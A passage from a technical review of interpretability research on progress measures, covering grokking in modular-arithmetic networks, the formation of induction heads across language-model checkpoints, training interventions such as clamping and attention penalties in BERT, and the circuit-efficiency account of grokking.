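One would expect a measure designed for the Clock to fail on a Pizza network, but the formulas suggest that it would look as though it worked. The additional factor can be written as a sum of waves in x = w(a−b):

|cos(x/2)| = 2/π + (4/3π) cos x − (4/15π) cos 2x + …

Multiplying the first term by cos(w(a+b−c)) gives the Clock's score at 64 per cent of its strength. The restricted loss of Nanda and colleagues keeps only this part. The same multiplication turns the second term into waves in a alone and in b alone, at twice the key frequency. The ablation deletes these waves and the later terms.

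As a Pizza forms, the restricted loss should fall, as it does for a Clock. It should even be misleadingly low, because the part that it keeps gives every pair the same score, while the real network is weak on nearly opposite pairs. The excluded loss should also rise, because with one frequency, what remains after the deletion favours wrong answers for about 44 per cent of pairs. These results are calculated from the formulas, not measured, but they suggest that researchers could use both curves to tell roughly when the circuit forms and still misidentify it. Researchers could also think the circuit is ready before it works on every pair.

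The Clock formula also fits a Pizza network fairly well. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one frequency at a time, it explained about 75 per cent of the variance in the scores, compared with about 99 per cent for the Pizza formula. The Clock formula fitted Nanda and colleagues' networks trained with dropout about as well as it fitted the Pizza network, so a fit of this size cannot by itself show whether the dropout networks are Pizzas.

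A measure that tracked an earlier step of the mechanism would fail more visibly. For example, a measure of the products that attention computes would stay at zero in a Pizza network with constant attention, even as the network learned the task perfectly.

### One abstract algorithm for both?

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem makes it possible to split a modular sum into smaller ones. If a number between 0 and 11 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3 and remainder 3 when divided by 4, it must be 11. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and only one number is in both sets.

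A prime such as 59 cannot be split in this way, but a frequency can still narrow down the answer. At frequency 3, the neighbours of 10 on the circle are 30 and 49, because adding 20 moves a number one place past a full turn. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of neighbours an approximate coset. They prove that a first-layer neuron responding to a single frequency is active only on an approximate coset containing the right answer. Different frequencies pick out different sets, and the right answer is the number these sets share. In their experiments on networks with one to four layers, this description fits Clocks, Pizzas and networks without attention.

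If they are right, a measure of how strongly a network relies on a few frequencies would work for both algorithms, even if researchers did not know which one was forming. But it would miss some differences in behaviour. McCracken and colleagues' theorem about how many frequencies a network needs assumes that the network's output is a plain sum of cosines. That is the Clock's formula, so the theorem does not cover the Pizza's weak pairs.

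The algorithm of Chughtai and colleagues is also disputed. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and colleagues trained networks on permutations under the same conditions and found circuits based on cosets instead. Even if Chughtai and colleagues explained the mechanism wrongly, the restricted loss may still be useful if they identified the part of the neurons' activity that matters, because the loss doesn't depend on how the neurons produce it.

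Another option is to list the possible circuits before training. Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, do this for tasks that require a transformer to find and reuse patterns in its input. They prove that if the weights start in a low-dimensional set, they stay there during training. Each coordinate of this set describes one simple operation by an attention head. The starting weights determine which of several competing circuits forms, and sharp boundaries separate the regions that favour each circuit. They also use the coordinates to detect automatically which circuits a trained model has learned. Recording all of the coordinates during training would avoid having to choose one circuit to track in advance. Their experiments suggest that ordinary starting weights also move towards this set during training, but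 the proof does not show this.

### Grokking without a neural network

*Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) reports grokking of modular arithmetic in recursive feature machines, which have no neurons and do not use gradient descent. A recursive feature machine starts with a kernel machine, which predicts the answer to a new question from its similarity to the training questions. It then calculates gradients, which measure how sensitive the predictions are to each part of the input, and averages their outer products over the training questions. Each round produces a matrix that determines how the next one measures similarity.

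Such a model has no circuit of neurons to analyze, so a progress measure would have to come from the matrix. One candidate is how closely the matrix resembles its final version, but an observer can compute that only after training ends.

### What small tasks can establish

In small tasks, researchers can show that a known mechanism started to form before behaviour changed. The clearest cases are modular addition and S5, where they could test the network on every possible input and retrain it with new seeds using little compute.

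But this evidence leaves out the networks that researchers could not explain, since a circuit-based measure needs a known mechanism. Such networks may be common. About two thirds of Zhong and colleagues' one-layer transformers that solved modular addition fell outside their two well-understood types. If a measure moves before behaviour changes in the remaining third, that does not tell us how often one would have done so in the others, or whether researchers would have known what to measure.

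## Observing language models at saved checkpoints

Researchers understand only a small part of what happens inside a language model, but they understand the induction circuit well enough to measure it at saved checkpoints. This circuit continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the input.

### How the circuit completes a repeated sequence

Take the input A B C A B, where each letter is a token and the model has to predict the sixth. The circuit does this with two attention heads in different layers:

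1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each token to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. Position 3, which holds C, now also carries the information that a B came before it.
2. In a later layer, an induction head compares the current token, the B at position 5, with what each earlier position carries about its predecessor. Position 3 matches, so the head gives it most of its attention.
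3. The induction head copies the token it attends to, which raises the logit for C.

The rule works for any tokens, including combinations that never occurred in training. It needs two layers. A head sets its attention weights by comparing the current position with each earlier one, and the C at position 3 contains no information about the token before it until a previous-token head in an earlier layer has added that information. The previous-token head is therefore a candidate precursor.

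Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research tested this description on two-layer models in a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022). He replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by removing the head this version recovered. Exact previous-token attention recovered 99 per cent. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token, recovered about 65 per cent. Also matching on the last two tokens added 10 points. The description is therefore nearly complete for the previous-token head but rougher for the induction head.

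Olsson and colleagues also found evidence of another induction mechanism in OpenAI's GPT-2. The first head attends to an earlier copy of the current token and copies its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that position. This mechanism doesn't need a previous-token head, so a measure of previous-token attention would track the wrong precursor.

### Scoring the circuit

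The previous-token score is the average share of its attention that a head gives to the token just before the current one. The prefix-matching score, also called the induction score, is the average share that a head gives to the token an induction head should attend to, which is the C at position 3 in the example. For this score, the model runs on a random sequence of tokens followed by a repeat of it. The tokens are random so that the model can't use what it learned about language to predict the repeat.

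Olsson and colleagues count a head as an induction head only if it has a high prefix-matching score and also copies, meaning that it raises the logit of the token it attends to. In their models with more than 16 layers, a few heads matched prefixes well but lowered that logit.

The third score, the copy advantage, measures behaviour. It is how much better the model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears, measured in nats, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. A copy advantage of 2 nats means that the model gives the right token about 7 times as much probability on the repeat as the first time, and 9.7 nats means about 16,000 times as much.

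The two attention scores can jump even when the weights change steadily. A head converts match strengths into shares of attention with the same formula that converts logits into probabilities. Suppose there are 500 earlier positions, and the right one has a match strength x higher than the other 499, which are all equal. The right position's share is e^x/(e^x + 499). As x rises from 0 to 4, the share goes from 0.002 to 0.10, and as x rises from 4 to 8, it goes from 0.10 to 0.86. A head may therefore have begun to form even when its score is close to zero. To check their attention-based score, Olsson and colleagues also calculated, directly from the weights of small models, how strongly each head matches on what a previous-token head has written. The two measures agreed well.

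### The change in 34 models

Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic analysed 34 transformers, each trained once. The small models had one to six layers. Some had only attention heads, and others also had neurons. Six "full-scale" models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters. A few others had a modified architecture that makes induction heads easier to form.

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning, a model's use of earlier text to predict later text, by comparing the loss on the 50th and 500th tokens of a passage. Early in training, the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats easier to predict than the 50th. Over a window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion training tokens (about 1 to 3 billion for the small models), this gap rose to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window. The one-layer models, which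 cannot form induction heads, never acquired much in-context learning.

The loss curve had a bump in the window, a stretch where the loss fell more steeply than before or after. This was the only part of training where the curve was not convex. For the large models, it came about 1 to 2 per cent of the way through training.

The models' predictions on individual tokens changed as expected from a copying rule, including its mistakes. In the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became better at completing "Dursleys" after the name had appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs".

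The agreement between these curves is much better established for the small models than for the large ones. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each small model, about one per 50 million tokens, so a window of 2 billion tokens contains about 40. They had only 14 or 15 checkpoints of each full-scale model, with the number of steps doubling from one to the next. In the four smaller full-scale models, one checkpoint is at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next is at about 4.3 billion, so only one falls inside the window. With so few points, two curves can appear to rise together even if one rose well before the other. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that co-occurrence is weaker evidence in these models.

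The models are also not independent cases, because all models trained on the same dataset saw the same examples in the same order. Olsson and colleagues state that the window does not correspond to a scheduled change in the training settings, but the small models' learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with their window. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through a similar change, so the order of examples in one dataset cannot fully explain it.

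The main limitation of the induction scores as a progress measure is that they rose in the same window as in-context learning. They help explain the change but can't be used to predict it. An early warning would have to come from something that forms sooner, such as the previous-token head.

### Whether the precursor comes first

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a preprint by Howe, looks for early signs of a change in behaviour in public checkpoints from five training runs of Pythia, a family of open language models. The runs cover models with 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 1.07 billion training tokens, the highest previous-token score in the early layers was already 0.37, about ten times its starting level, while the highest induction score was 0.019 and the copy advantage was 0.022 nats. By the next checkpoint, the last two had risen to 0.93 and 9.7 nats.

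Howe then fixed two thresholds, a previous-token score of 0.10 and a copy advantage of 2 nats, and applied them to two generations of OLMo, open models from the Allen Institute for AI. In both, the previous-token head came first:

| Models | Checkpoint, in tokens | Previous-token score | Copy advantage, in nats | First checkpoint with a copy advantage of 2 nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.022 | about 2.1 billion |
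| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion |

Howe did not train these models, which come from different families and were trained on different data, so the results are good evidence that the order is common. They give little information about the lead time because the checkpoints are far apart. In OLMo-2, copying could have appeared at any point between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 21 billion tokens. In Pythia, the gap is from step 512 to step 1,000, and nobody can recover the order of events within it from the published checkpoints.

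Howe compared the previous-token score with a threshold on the training loss, chosen in hindsight to perform as well as possible. The score gave the earlier warning in four of the five Pythia runs, and its warning never came after the event. But the loss threshold also gave about one checkpoint of warning, more than Howe had predicted.

The previous-token score led by one to eight checkpoints. If Howe counted every published checkpoint, the eighth one before step 1,000 is step 4, when the model has seen only about 8 million tokens. A warning that early is more likely to come from a head that happened to favour the previous token than from the start of a circuit.

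All five Pythia runs acquired copying at the same checkpoint, so an observer who had seen one of them could have predicted the others by counting steps. In one run, of a 70-million-parameter model, the ability later weakened, and the induction score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens. Howe first defined acquisition as reaching half of a run's own maximum, but switched to fixed thresholds after an outlier late in one run made this definition unworkable.

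In one artificial task, the precursor gives no warning. Gonon, Cordonnier and Boumal (2026), in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy*, trained transformers on sequences of random vectors. The last vector is correlated with one earlier vector, at a random position, and the model has to predict the vector that followed the earlier one. This requires the same two steps as induction, and the trained networks developed previous-token heads in an earlier layer and induction heads in a later one. The scores for both kinds of head stayed close to their random baselines while the loss was flat, then rose to nearly 1 exactly when the loss dropped. Further runs with 2 to 32 layers and up to 1,024 vectors showed the same pattern, although the settings affected when the loss dropped and how sharply.

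A plausible explanation for the difference is that a previous-token head is useful on its own in ordinary text. Knowing the last two words helps to predict the next one, so training can favour a previous-token head before any induction head exists. In the task of Gonon and colleagues, the vectors are independent of each other, so information about the previous one is useless until an induction head can use it. If this is right, the warning depends on the previous-token head having a separate use, not on the circuit itself, and it would be unsafe to assume that the components of other circuits also form one at a time.

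### Different seeds, different times

Small Pythia models have public checkpoints from several runs of the same configuration. They are therefore an exception to Howe's argument that public checkpoints cannot test forecasts for individual runs because they contain only one run per configuration. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) used ten seeds at each of five sizes (14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters). Each run has 154 checkpoints, saved at the start, at every power of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

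They tested each model on single prompts. One prompt listed the numbers 1 to 9, then restarted at 1 and stopped at 8, so the correct next number was 9. Three other tasks tested repetition, pattern completion and identifying the indirect object in a sentence. They counted an ability as present if the correct token was the model's most likely answer at the final checkpoint. To find when it first appeared, they used binary search, which needs about 8 evaluations instead of 154, and took the midpoint between the last failing checkpoint and the first successful one.

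Some of the smaller models never learned to continue the list of numbers, depending on their seed, but all ten models learned it at both 160 million and 410 million parameters. Larger models learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied widely between runs that differed only in their seed. Baherwani and colleagues call this timing random, but only in the sense that model size and training settings do not determine it. It could still be predictable from measurements inside each run. Researchers could also use the runs that never learned the task to count false alarms.

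This variation need not contradict the finding that five Pythia runs learned to copy at the same checkpoint, because the two studies measured different things. Howe measured copying on random sequences, a general ability, while Baherwani and colleagues measured whether one particular answer had overtaken all others. A model can acquire a working induction circuit at a predictable time and still differ from other runs in when that circuit outweighs other influences on a given prompt. The wide gap between checkpoints could also hide differences of a few hundred steps in when Howe's runs began to copy.

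In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a much smaller model, a two-layer attention-only transformer with 3 million parameters, trained for 50,000 steps with four seeds. They measured how changes to each head's weights affect the loss on particular tokens, compared with the loss overall. The induction circuit formed during two middle stages of training, the second of which ended at step 17,500. They describe the whole circuit's development as remarkably similar across the four seeds, though they base this mainly on comparing plots.

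Baherwani and colleagues also looked for the cause of each jump by comparing the checkpoints just before and just after it. They ran the earlier model on the prompt, replacing one head's attention pattern at a time with that head's pattern from the later model. They tested every head this way and kept the 16 that most raised the probability of the right answer. They excluded heads that had only shifted attention to the first token, a common pattern that does not move useful information. Transplanting all 16 patterns together closed the performance gap between the two checkpoints. One of these heads had changed from roughly uniform attention to attending to the previous token, and another had learned to attend to the token to be copied.

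This method cannot detect a precursor that formed before the earlier checkpoint. If a previous-token head already had its pattern by then, transplanting the later pattern would change nothing, and the head would not be among the 16. When both heads appear between the same two checkpoints, their order is unknown, because the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2 billion tokens of Pythia training.

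The jumps may also be less abrupt than they look. Baherwani and colleagues plotted the probability of the right token, which they describe as a continuous measure. But if the loss on that token fell steadily from 10 to 3 nats, its probability would rise only from 0.005 to 5 per cent, which would look flat on most plots. Plotting the logarithm of the probability would better show whether the ability was building up before the jump.

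Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary tasks in models with fewer than a billion parameters. They leave open whether more sophisticated abilities behave the same way.

### Induction heads that come and go

In the grokking experiments, researchers identified the key frequencies of the finished network and tracked them backwards. The same approach would give a misleading picture of induction. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint, followed three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which activates only some of its 7 billion parameters for each token. Xu scored every head separately at a series of checkpoints by how many times more attention it gave to the induction target than to other positions. A score of 50 or more counted as an induction head. (The paper counts ten checkpoints per model, but its list of limitations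 gives eight for OLMoE.)

The heads that passed this test when the circuit first appeared were largely not the heads that passed it at the end. Xu divided the number of heads in both sets by the number in either, which gives 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The result was 0.33 for Pythia and OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. Some of the individual scores changed enormously:

| Model | Head | Score when the circuit first appeared | Final score |
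|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | layer 7, head 15 | 165 | 3 |
| OLMoE | layer 6, head 1 | 156 | 1 |
| OLMoE | layer 9, head 8 | 25 | 165 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 4, head 4 | 172 | 182 |
| Pythia 1B | layer 5, head 7 | 164 | about 50 |
| OLMo 1B | layer 12, head 8 | 1 | 56 |

A researcher who tracked only OLMoE's final induction heads would miss the two that were strongest when the circuit appeared, and so would date the circuit too late or underestimate how fast it grew. Taking the highest score among all heads at each checkpoint, as Howe did, avoids this problem. In OLMo, heads joined the circuit but none left, so the low overlap there comes from heads that joined late.

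Some heads that lose their induction score still contribute to induction. Xu removed groups of heads and measured the change in accuracy on artificial induction prompts. In Pythia, removing the early heads that later faded lowered accuracy by 10.2 percentage points when the circuit first appeared, but did not lower it at the end of training, when those heads attended mainly to the first token. In OLMoE, layer 6 head 1 had become a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, and removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 points. Removing another duplicate-token head, which had never scored above 1 for induction, lowered accuracy by 3.2 points. Xu describes finding the earlier copy as a step in the induction circuit. That fits the route found in GPT-2 better than the one with a previous-token head, but removing heads does not show which route OLMoE uses.

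These effects are hard to interpret because the models did poorly on the test, getting only about 4 to 5 per cent of the artificial prompts right at the end of training. Accuracy must have been higher early on, since removing a few heads then lowered it by more than 10 points. The ability to do induction therefore seems to have weakened on this test, although Xu concludes that it is stable while its heads change. Each model also had only one training run, so the results don't show whether other seeds would produce the same amount of turnover.

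Xu also reports a signal that rises before a head's induction score does. It measures how varied a head's output is across 2,000 prompts. Xu breaks the outputs down into independent directions, calculates the share pᵢ of the total squared size that lies along each one, and takes exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The result, called the participation ratio, is 1 if every output lies along a single direction and n if the outputs are spread equally over n directions. For the strongest induction head in the finished Pythia model, layer 4 head 4, the values were:

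| Training tokens | Participation ratio | Induction score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 0.54 billion | 27.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.07 billion | 13.2 | 3.9 |
| 6.29 billion | 48.1 | 171.8 |

Xu describes this as a twelvefold lead in tokens, from 0.54 to 6.29 billion. The real lead is probably much shorter, because in a separate check of the same model at step 1,000, or about 2.1 billion tokens, the strongest induction score was already 125. At least one head had therefore passed the threshold of 50 long before the point at which Xu places the circuit. This also makes the "first appearance" in the comparison of early and late heads too late for Pythia.

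The participation ratio is also not specific to induction. It rises for heads that attend to the first token and for general-purpose heads in the first two layers, and Xu warns that ranking heads by it does not single out the induction circuit. A rise therefore indicates that a head is becoming specialised, but does not identify its function.

### Why rising together does not establish a cause

Even if the curves rose at exactly the same time, that wouldn't establish what produced in-context learning. The alternative Olsson and colleagues find most compelling is that the model learns during the window to combine the work of heads in different layers, which could make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that improve in-context learning. Induction heads and in-context learning would then rise together because both depend on that change. The mechanisms may also change after the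 window, even though the in-context learning score stays constant. The model's predictions at token 50 keep improving, so keeping the same lead at token 500 may require new mechanisms.

Olsson and colleagues narrowed the possibilities for small models by ablation, removing heads one at a time. In attention-only models, they found that almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads, from the start of the window to the end of training. In small models that also had neurons, they considered the evidence only suggestive, because removing a head can disrupt neurons that rely on it in other ways. They did not run these tests on the full-scale models, where the compute required grows faster than model size.

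By transplanting attention patterns, Baherwani and colleagues showed that just before the jump, the model lacked little besides the right patterns. Their experiment does not show why those patterns formed when they did, or whether the model would have gained the ability another way without them. Answering these questions requires intervening in training.

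## Intervening in training to test cause

A measure that rises before an ability appears may track a cause of that ability or only something that accompanies it. To find out which, researchers change the mechanism during training and check whether the ability changes. A component is necessary if the network fails to acquire the ability when researchers prevent the component from forming. It is sufficient if supplying it alone produces the ability. It is only correlated if the ability arrives on the same schedule whether researchers suppress or strengthen the component. Many results fall between these cases, because the ability arrives earlier, later or in a weaker form.

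### Supplying parts of an induction circuit ready-made

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with two attention layers and no neurons on a matching task. The input is a picture of a handwritten character, its label, a second picture, its label, and one of the two pictures again. For the input A 0 B 1 A, the right answer is 0. The labels change at random from one sequence to the next, so the network has to look the answer up in the sequence. For a long time it guessed between the two labels it had seen and was right half the time. Then the loss dropped to nearly zero as induction heads formed in the second layer.

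Singh and colleagues split the circuit into five computations:

1. A first-layer head attends to the previous token.
2. The head copies that token's information forward, so the position of label 0 now also carries the information that an A came before it.
3. A second-layer head reads the right parts of what each position holds: what to look for, what to compare it with, and what to pass on.
4. The second-layer head matches the final A with the position that carries an A.
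5. It copies the label at that position to the output.

They then fixed some of these computations throughout training, a method they call clamping. At every step, they overwrote the chosen activations (the numbers passing through the network) with the values of a perfect circuit, and gradient descent trained everything else. Fixing the weights instead would not have worked well, because different networks store the same information in different places. When they gave a network the finished first layer of a run with another seed, its second layer learned much more slowly than with the finished first layer of its own seed.

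These are the results for a network with a single active head in its second layer:

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All five computations | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention to the previous token | Computations 2 to 5 | Plateau and drop of a similar shape |
| The whole previous-token head | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
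| Copying | Previous-token head and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Previous-token head and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential |
| Previous-token head and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential, no plateau |

From this they conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the transition: the previous-token head (computations 1 and 2), matching (4 and the part of 3 that serves it) and copying (5 and the rest of 3). The network learns each one smoothly when the other two are in place. Earlier work focused on the first two and treated copying as easy.

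The toy network with two weights, u and v, shows why this happens. The product uv took 5.8 units of time to reach 0.1 and another 2.2 to reach 0.9. If we clamp v at 1, u grows at the rate 1 − u, so the product reaches 0.1 after 0.1 units and still takes 2.2 more to reach 0.9. Clamping removes the plateau without shortening the later rise. Singh and colleagues prove that the corresponding problem with three vectors also has a saddle point where all three are zero. They do not prove how hard this saddle is to leave, but in their simulation the plateau was longer when all three vectors had to be learned than when one was clamped.

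None of the three subcircuits is sufficient on its own, since the network still has to learn the others. The result for attention to the previous token matters most for forecasting. In that run, a previous-token score would have been perfect from step 0, yet the plateau remained and the transition moved only slightly. At least in this task, then, the score is a poor predictor of when the transition will happen. When Singh and colleagues forced all eight first-layer heads to attend to the previous token, learning slowed severely. They suspect this is because some of those heads normally help with copying.

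No particular induction head was necessary either. Networks trained with only one of the eight second-layer heads active learned the task whichever head it was, though more slowly than the full network. A network with one head forced to attend only to the wrong label also learned the task, apparently by copying both labels and subtracting the wrong one. That head's induction score would have been −1, the lowest possible value, even though the network solved the task.

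Singh and colleagues also argue that progress measures are correlational, even when researchers compute them by ablating each checkpoint. They took the checkpoints of an ordinary run, gave each one perfect matching and recorded the loss, which then measured how well the checkpoint copied. This loss also dropped suddenly, although clamped training shows that a network can learn copying smoothly. In the ordinary run, copying could hardly improve until matching gave it something to copy. The measure did correctly show that copying is quicker to learn than the rest. A progress measure can therefore show when a part was in place, but not what held it back.

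The data also affects which part of the circuit holds it back. Adding more kinds of character slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while adding more labels slowed copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the transition, so tracking only matching would have explained the first delay but not the second. These results come from a small network on an artificial task, and clamping the previous-token head makes the task slightly easier than normal because it keeps apart information that a real network mixes together.

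### Making induction heads easier to form

Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture instead, in models trained on text. A head compares the current position with a list of numbers, called a key, at each earlier one. Normally the first layer's keys describe only the token at that position. In what Olsson and colleagues call the smeared-key architecture, each head h mixes in the key of the previous token:

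k_j ← σ(α)·k_j + (1 − σ(α))·k_{j−1}

Here j is the position, α is a number each head learns, and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A head with these keys doesn't need a previous-token head to find the token that followed an earlier copy of the current one, so even a one-layer model can have induction heads.

One-layer models with smeared keys acquired in-context learning, which ordinary one-layer models never did to any great extent. Models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than their ordinary versions. This fits the clamping results, since smeared keys perform the function of the whole previous-token head, not just its attention pattern.

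The one-layer result also counts against the alternative explanation that in-context learning and induction heads both follow from the model learning to combine heads in different layers. A one-layer model cannot do this, yet it still improved. So cross-layer combination in general is not necessary for the improvement, and easier access to induction is apparently enough to make it happen earlier. Other mechanisms could still contribute in deeper models. Olsson and colleagues call induction heads the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and they rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. The change also gives every head access to pairs of tokens, which may help with more than induction.

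### Suppressing and promoting syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) intervened in the training of a larger model, BERT, a 12-layer language model that learns by filling in hidden words. They trained it on books and Wikipedia. In such models, some attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds ugly nests", one head might link "nests" to "ugly" and another might link it to "builds". To measure this, they inferred each sentence's grammatical structure from the attention weights and compared it with linguists' annotations. The unlabeled attachment score is the share of words linked to the right partner.

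They measured grammatical ability with BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs, each with only one acceptable sentence. The model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability, so random guessing scores 0.5 on average.

In all three seeds the loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps. The attachment score shot up at the start of this drop and then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise steeply shortly afterwards. The score rose before accuracy did, as an early warning must, but only shortly before and no more smoothly. Chen and colleagues also date each onset at the sharpest upward bend in the whole curve, which an observer can identify only afterwards.

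There was reason to doubt that the attention pattern mattered, because across seeds, models with higher attachment scores were not more capable. Chen and colleagues compare this possible side effect to what biologists call a spandrel, a trait such as the human chin that may have evolved as a by-product of something else. They add that removing a component from a trained network can also be misleading, because a component that has become useless may be so entangled with the rest that the network cannot work properly without it.

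So they added a term to the loss. For every pair of grammatically linked words, they took the largest attention weight between the two and multiplied it by a constant λ. A positive λ penalises the pattern and a negative λ rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps, where GLUE is a set of language-understanding tests that the model takes after further training:

| Model | Loss | GLUE | BLiMP |
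|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pattern promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Pattern suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Pattern suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Suppression removed the sudden rise in BLiMP accuracy and lowered the final score. Chen and colleagues conclude that the attention pattern is necessary for handling complex grammar. This is true of only part of the ability, because the suppressed model still scored well above chance (0.5), and they acknowledge that it eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it lost. The penalty also removes useful information along with the structure. A model penalized for attending from "nests" to "ugly" loses access to a useful word, and this alone could make it worse at grammar.

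Promoting the pattern raised the attachment score but did not improve BLiMP accuracy, and it made results on the other two measures much worse. Strengthening the pattern beyond what a model develops by itself is therefore not enough to improve grammatical ability. In the promoted model, BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply before the attachment score levelled off, and Chen and colleagues suggest that the pattern only has to pass some threshold. This would also explain why higher scores don't correlate with better models across seeds. If so, the score could show whether the ability is likely to appear, but not how strong it will be.

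The timing of the penalty also mattered. Under suppression, the loss had a separate early bend at around 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Suppressing the pattern for only 3,000 steps made it appear sooner and more strongly once they lifted the penalty. After much longer suppression, the pattern never made its usual jump, and the worst models came from lifting the penalty during the competing strategy's transition. The small gain in the last row of the table deserves some caution because Chen and colleagues chose 3,000 steps for giving the lowest test loss at this same checkpoint, and the advantage stopped being significant with longer training.

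### Circuit efficiency and the amount of data

In modular addition, the Fourier circuit replaces memorised answers even though the network already answers its training questions correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to the Fourier circuit being more efficient than the memorising one. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which favours larger logits, plus a weight-decay penalty of α/2 times the sum of the network's squared weights. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with a smaller parameter norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights. Training can therefore lower the total loss by moving weight from the inefficient circuit to the efficient one, without changing any training answer.

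The increase in weight norm needed to produce a larger logit depends on depth. In a ReLU network with κ layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the output by c^κ. With three layers, doubling the norm is enough to make a logit eight times larger.

Varma and colleagues name three ingredients for grokking: the network has both a generalising circuit and a memorising one, the generalising circuit is more efficient, and it is learned more slowly. They tested these in a simulation that represented each circuit as a fixed lookup table and let gradient descent adjust the tables' strengths. With all three ingredients, test loss fell late, as in grokking, so together they are sufficient in this simple model. When the generalising table was made less efficient, test loss never fell. When both tables learned at the same speed, test loss fell together with training loss, with no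 delay.

More importantly, Varma and colleagues asked how efficiency depends on the amount of data. As in the task of combining two facts, a memorising circuit needs more weight as the training set grows, and a generalising one does not. Memorising should therefore need less weight than generalising for very small training sets and more for large ones, and the two should need the same weight at a critical dataset size in between. They drew several predictions from this and tested them on one-layer transformers that learned addition modulo 113.

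"Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency" measured the efficiency of memorising and generalising separately. Some networks were trained on random labels, which a network can only memorise. Others were trained on so much data that over 95 per cent of the size of their logits came from the trigonometric part, which generalises. The memorising networks needed a larger norm to produce the same logit when the dataset was larger, but the generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a great deal between seeds, and some memorising networks were more efficient than the generalising ones.

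Varma and colleagues also predicted ungrokking, in which a network that has already generalised loses the ability if it continues training on fewer examples than the critical size. They trained networks on all the questions and then continued training on a small subset. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the remaining questions fell to almost zero. As they had predicted, this size was the same for every strength of weight decay, because weight decay affects both circuits alike. They found the same behaviour on other tasks.

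Near the critical training-set size, the two circuits should be about equally efficient. The theory then allows either one to win outright, or a mixture that gets some unseen questions right, called semi-grokking. The experiment used 20 sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, or 12 to 16 per cent of all questions, with ten seeds at each size. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly ended in semi-grokking, and one shown in detail reached 83 per cent test accuracy. That is a small fraction, but a theory in which one circuit always wins would predict none.

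These experiments change the data, not the circuit itself, so they establish an earlier cause, the size of the training set, that determines which circuit dominates in the long run. They also show that a network can lose a strong generalising circuit. The critical size would help predict whether the ability will appear, and the restricted and excluded losses measure how far the circuit has developed, but neither predicts when the ability will appear. Varma and colleagues leave open why generalising circuits develop more slowly and why the delay grows so fast as the training set shrinks.

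According to this theory, the critical size does not depend on weight decay. An earlier result from Nanda and colleagues seems to contradict this, since their networks for addition modulo 53 generalised only after an increase in weight decay. But weight decay can still change how long grokking takes, and they stopped training after 40,000 epochs, so the networks probably needed more time at the lower weight decay. Some of Varma and colleagues' runs stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they generalised fully. This makes false alarms harder to count, because a run that looks like a failure may only have stopped too early.

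Weight decay is not strictly necessary for grokking. Nanda and colleagues' typical run without it never generalised, but Power and colleagues observed grokking without it. Varma and colleagues regard this as the biggest limitation of their explanation and speculate that gradient descent also favours efficient circuits in other ways.

### Removing gradient directions and adding curvature

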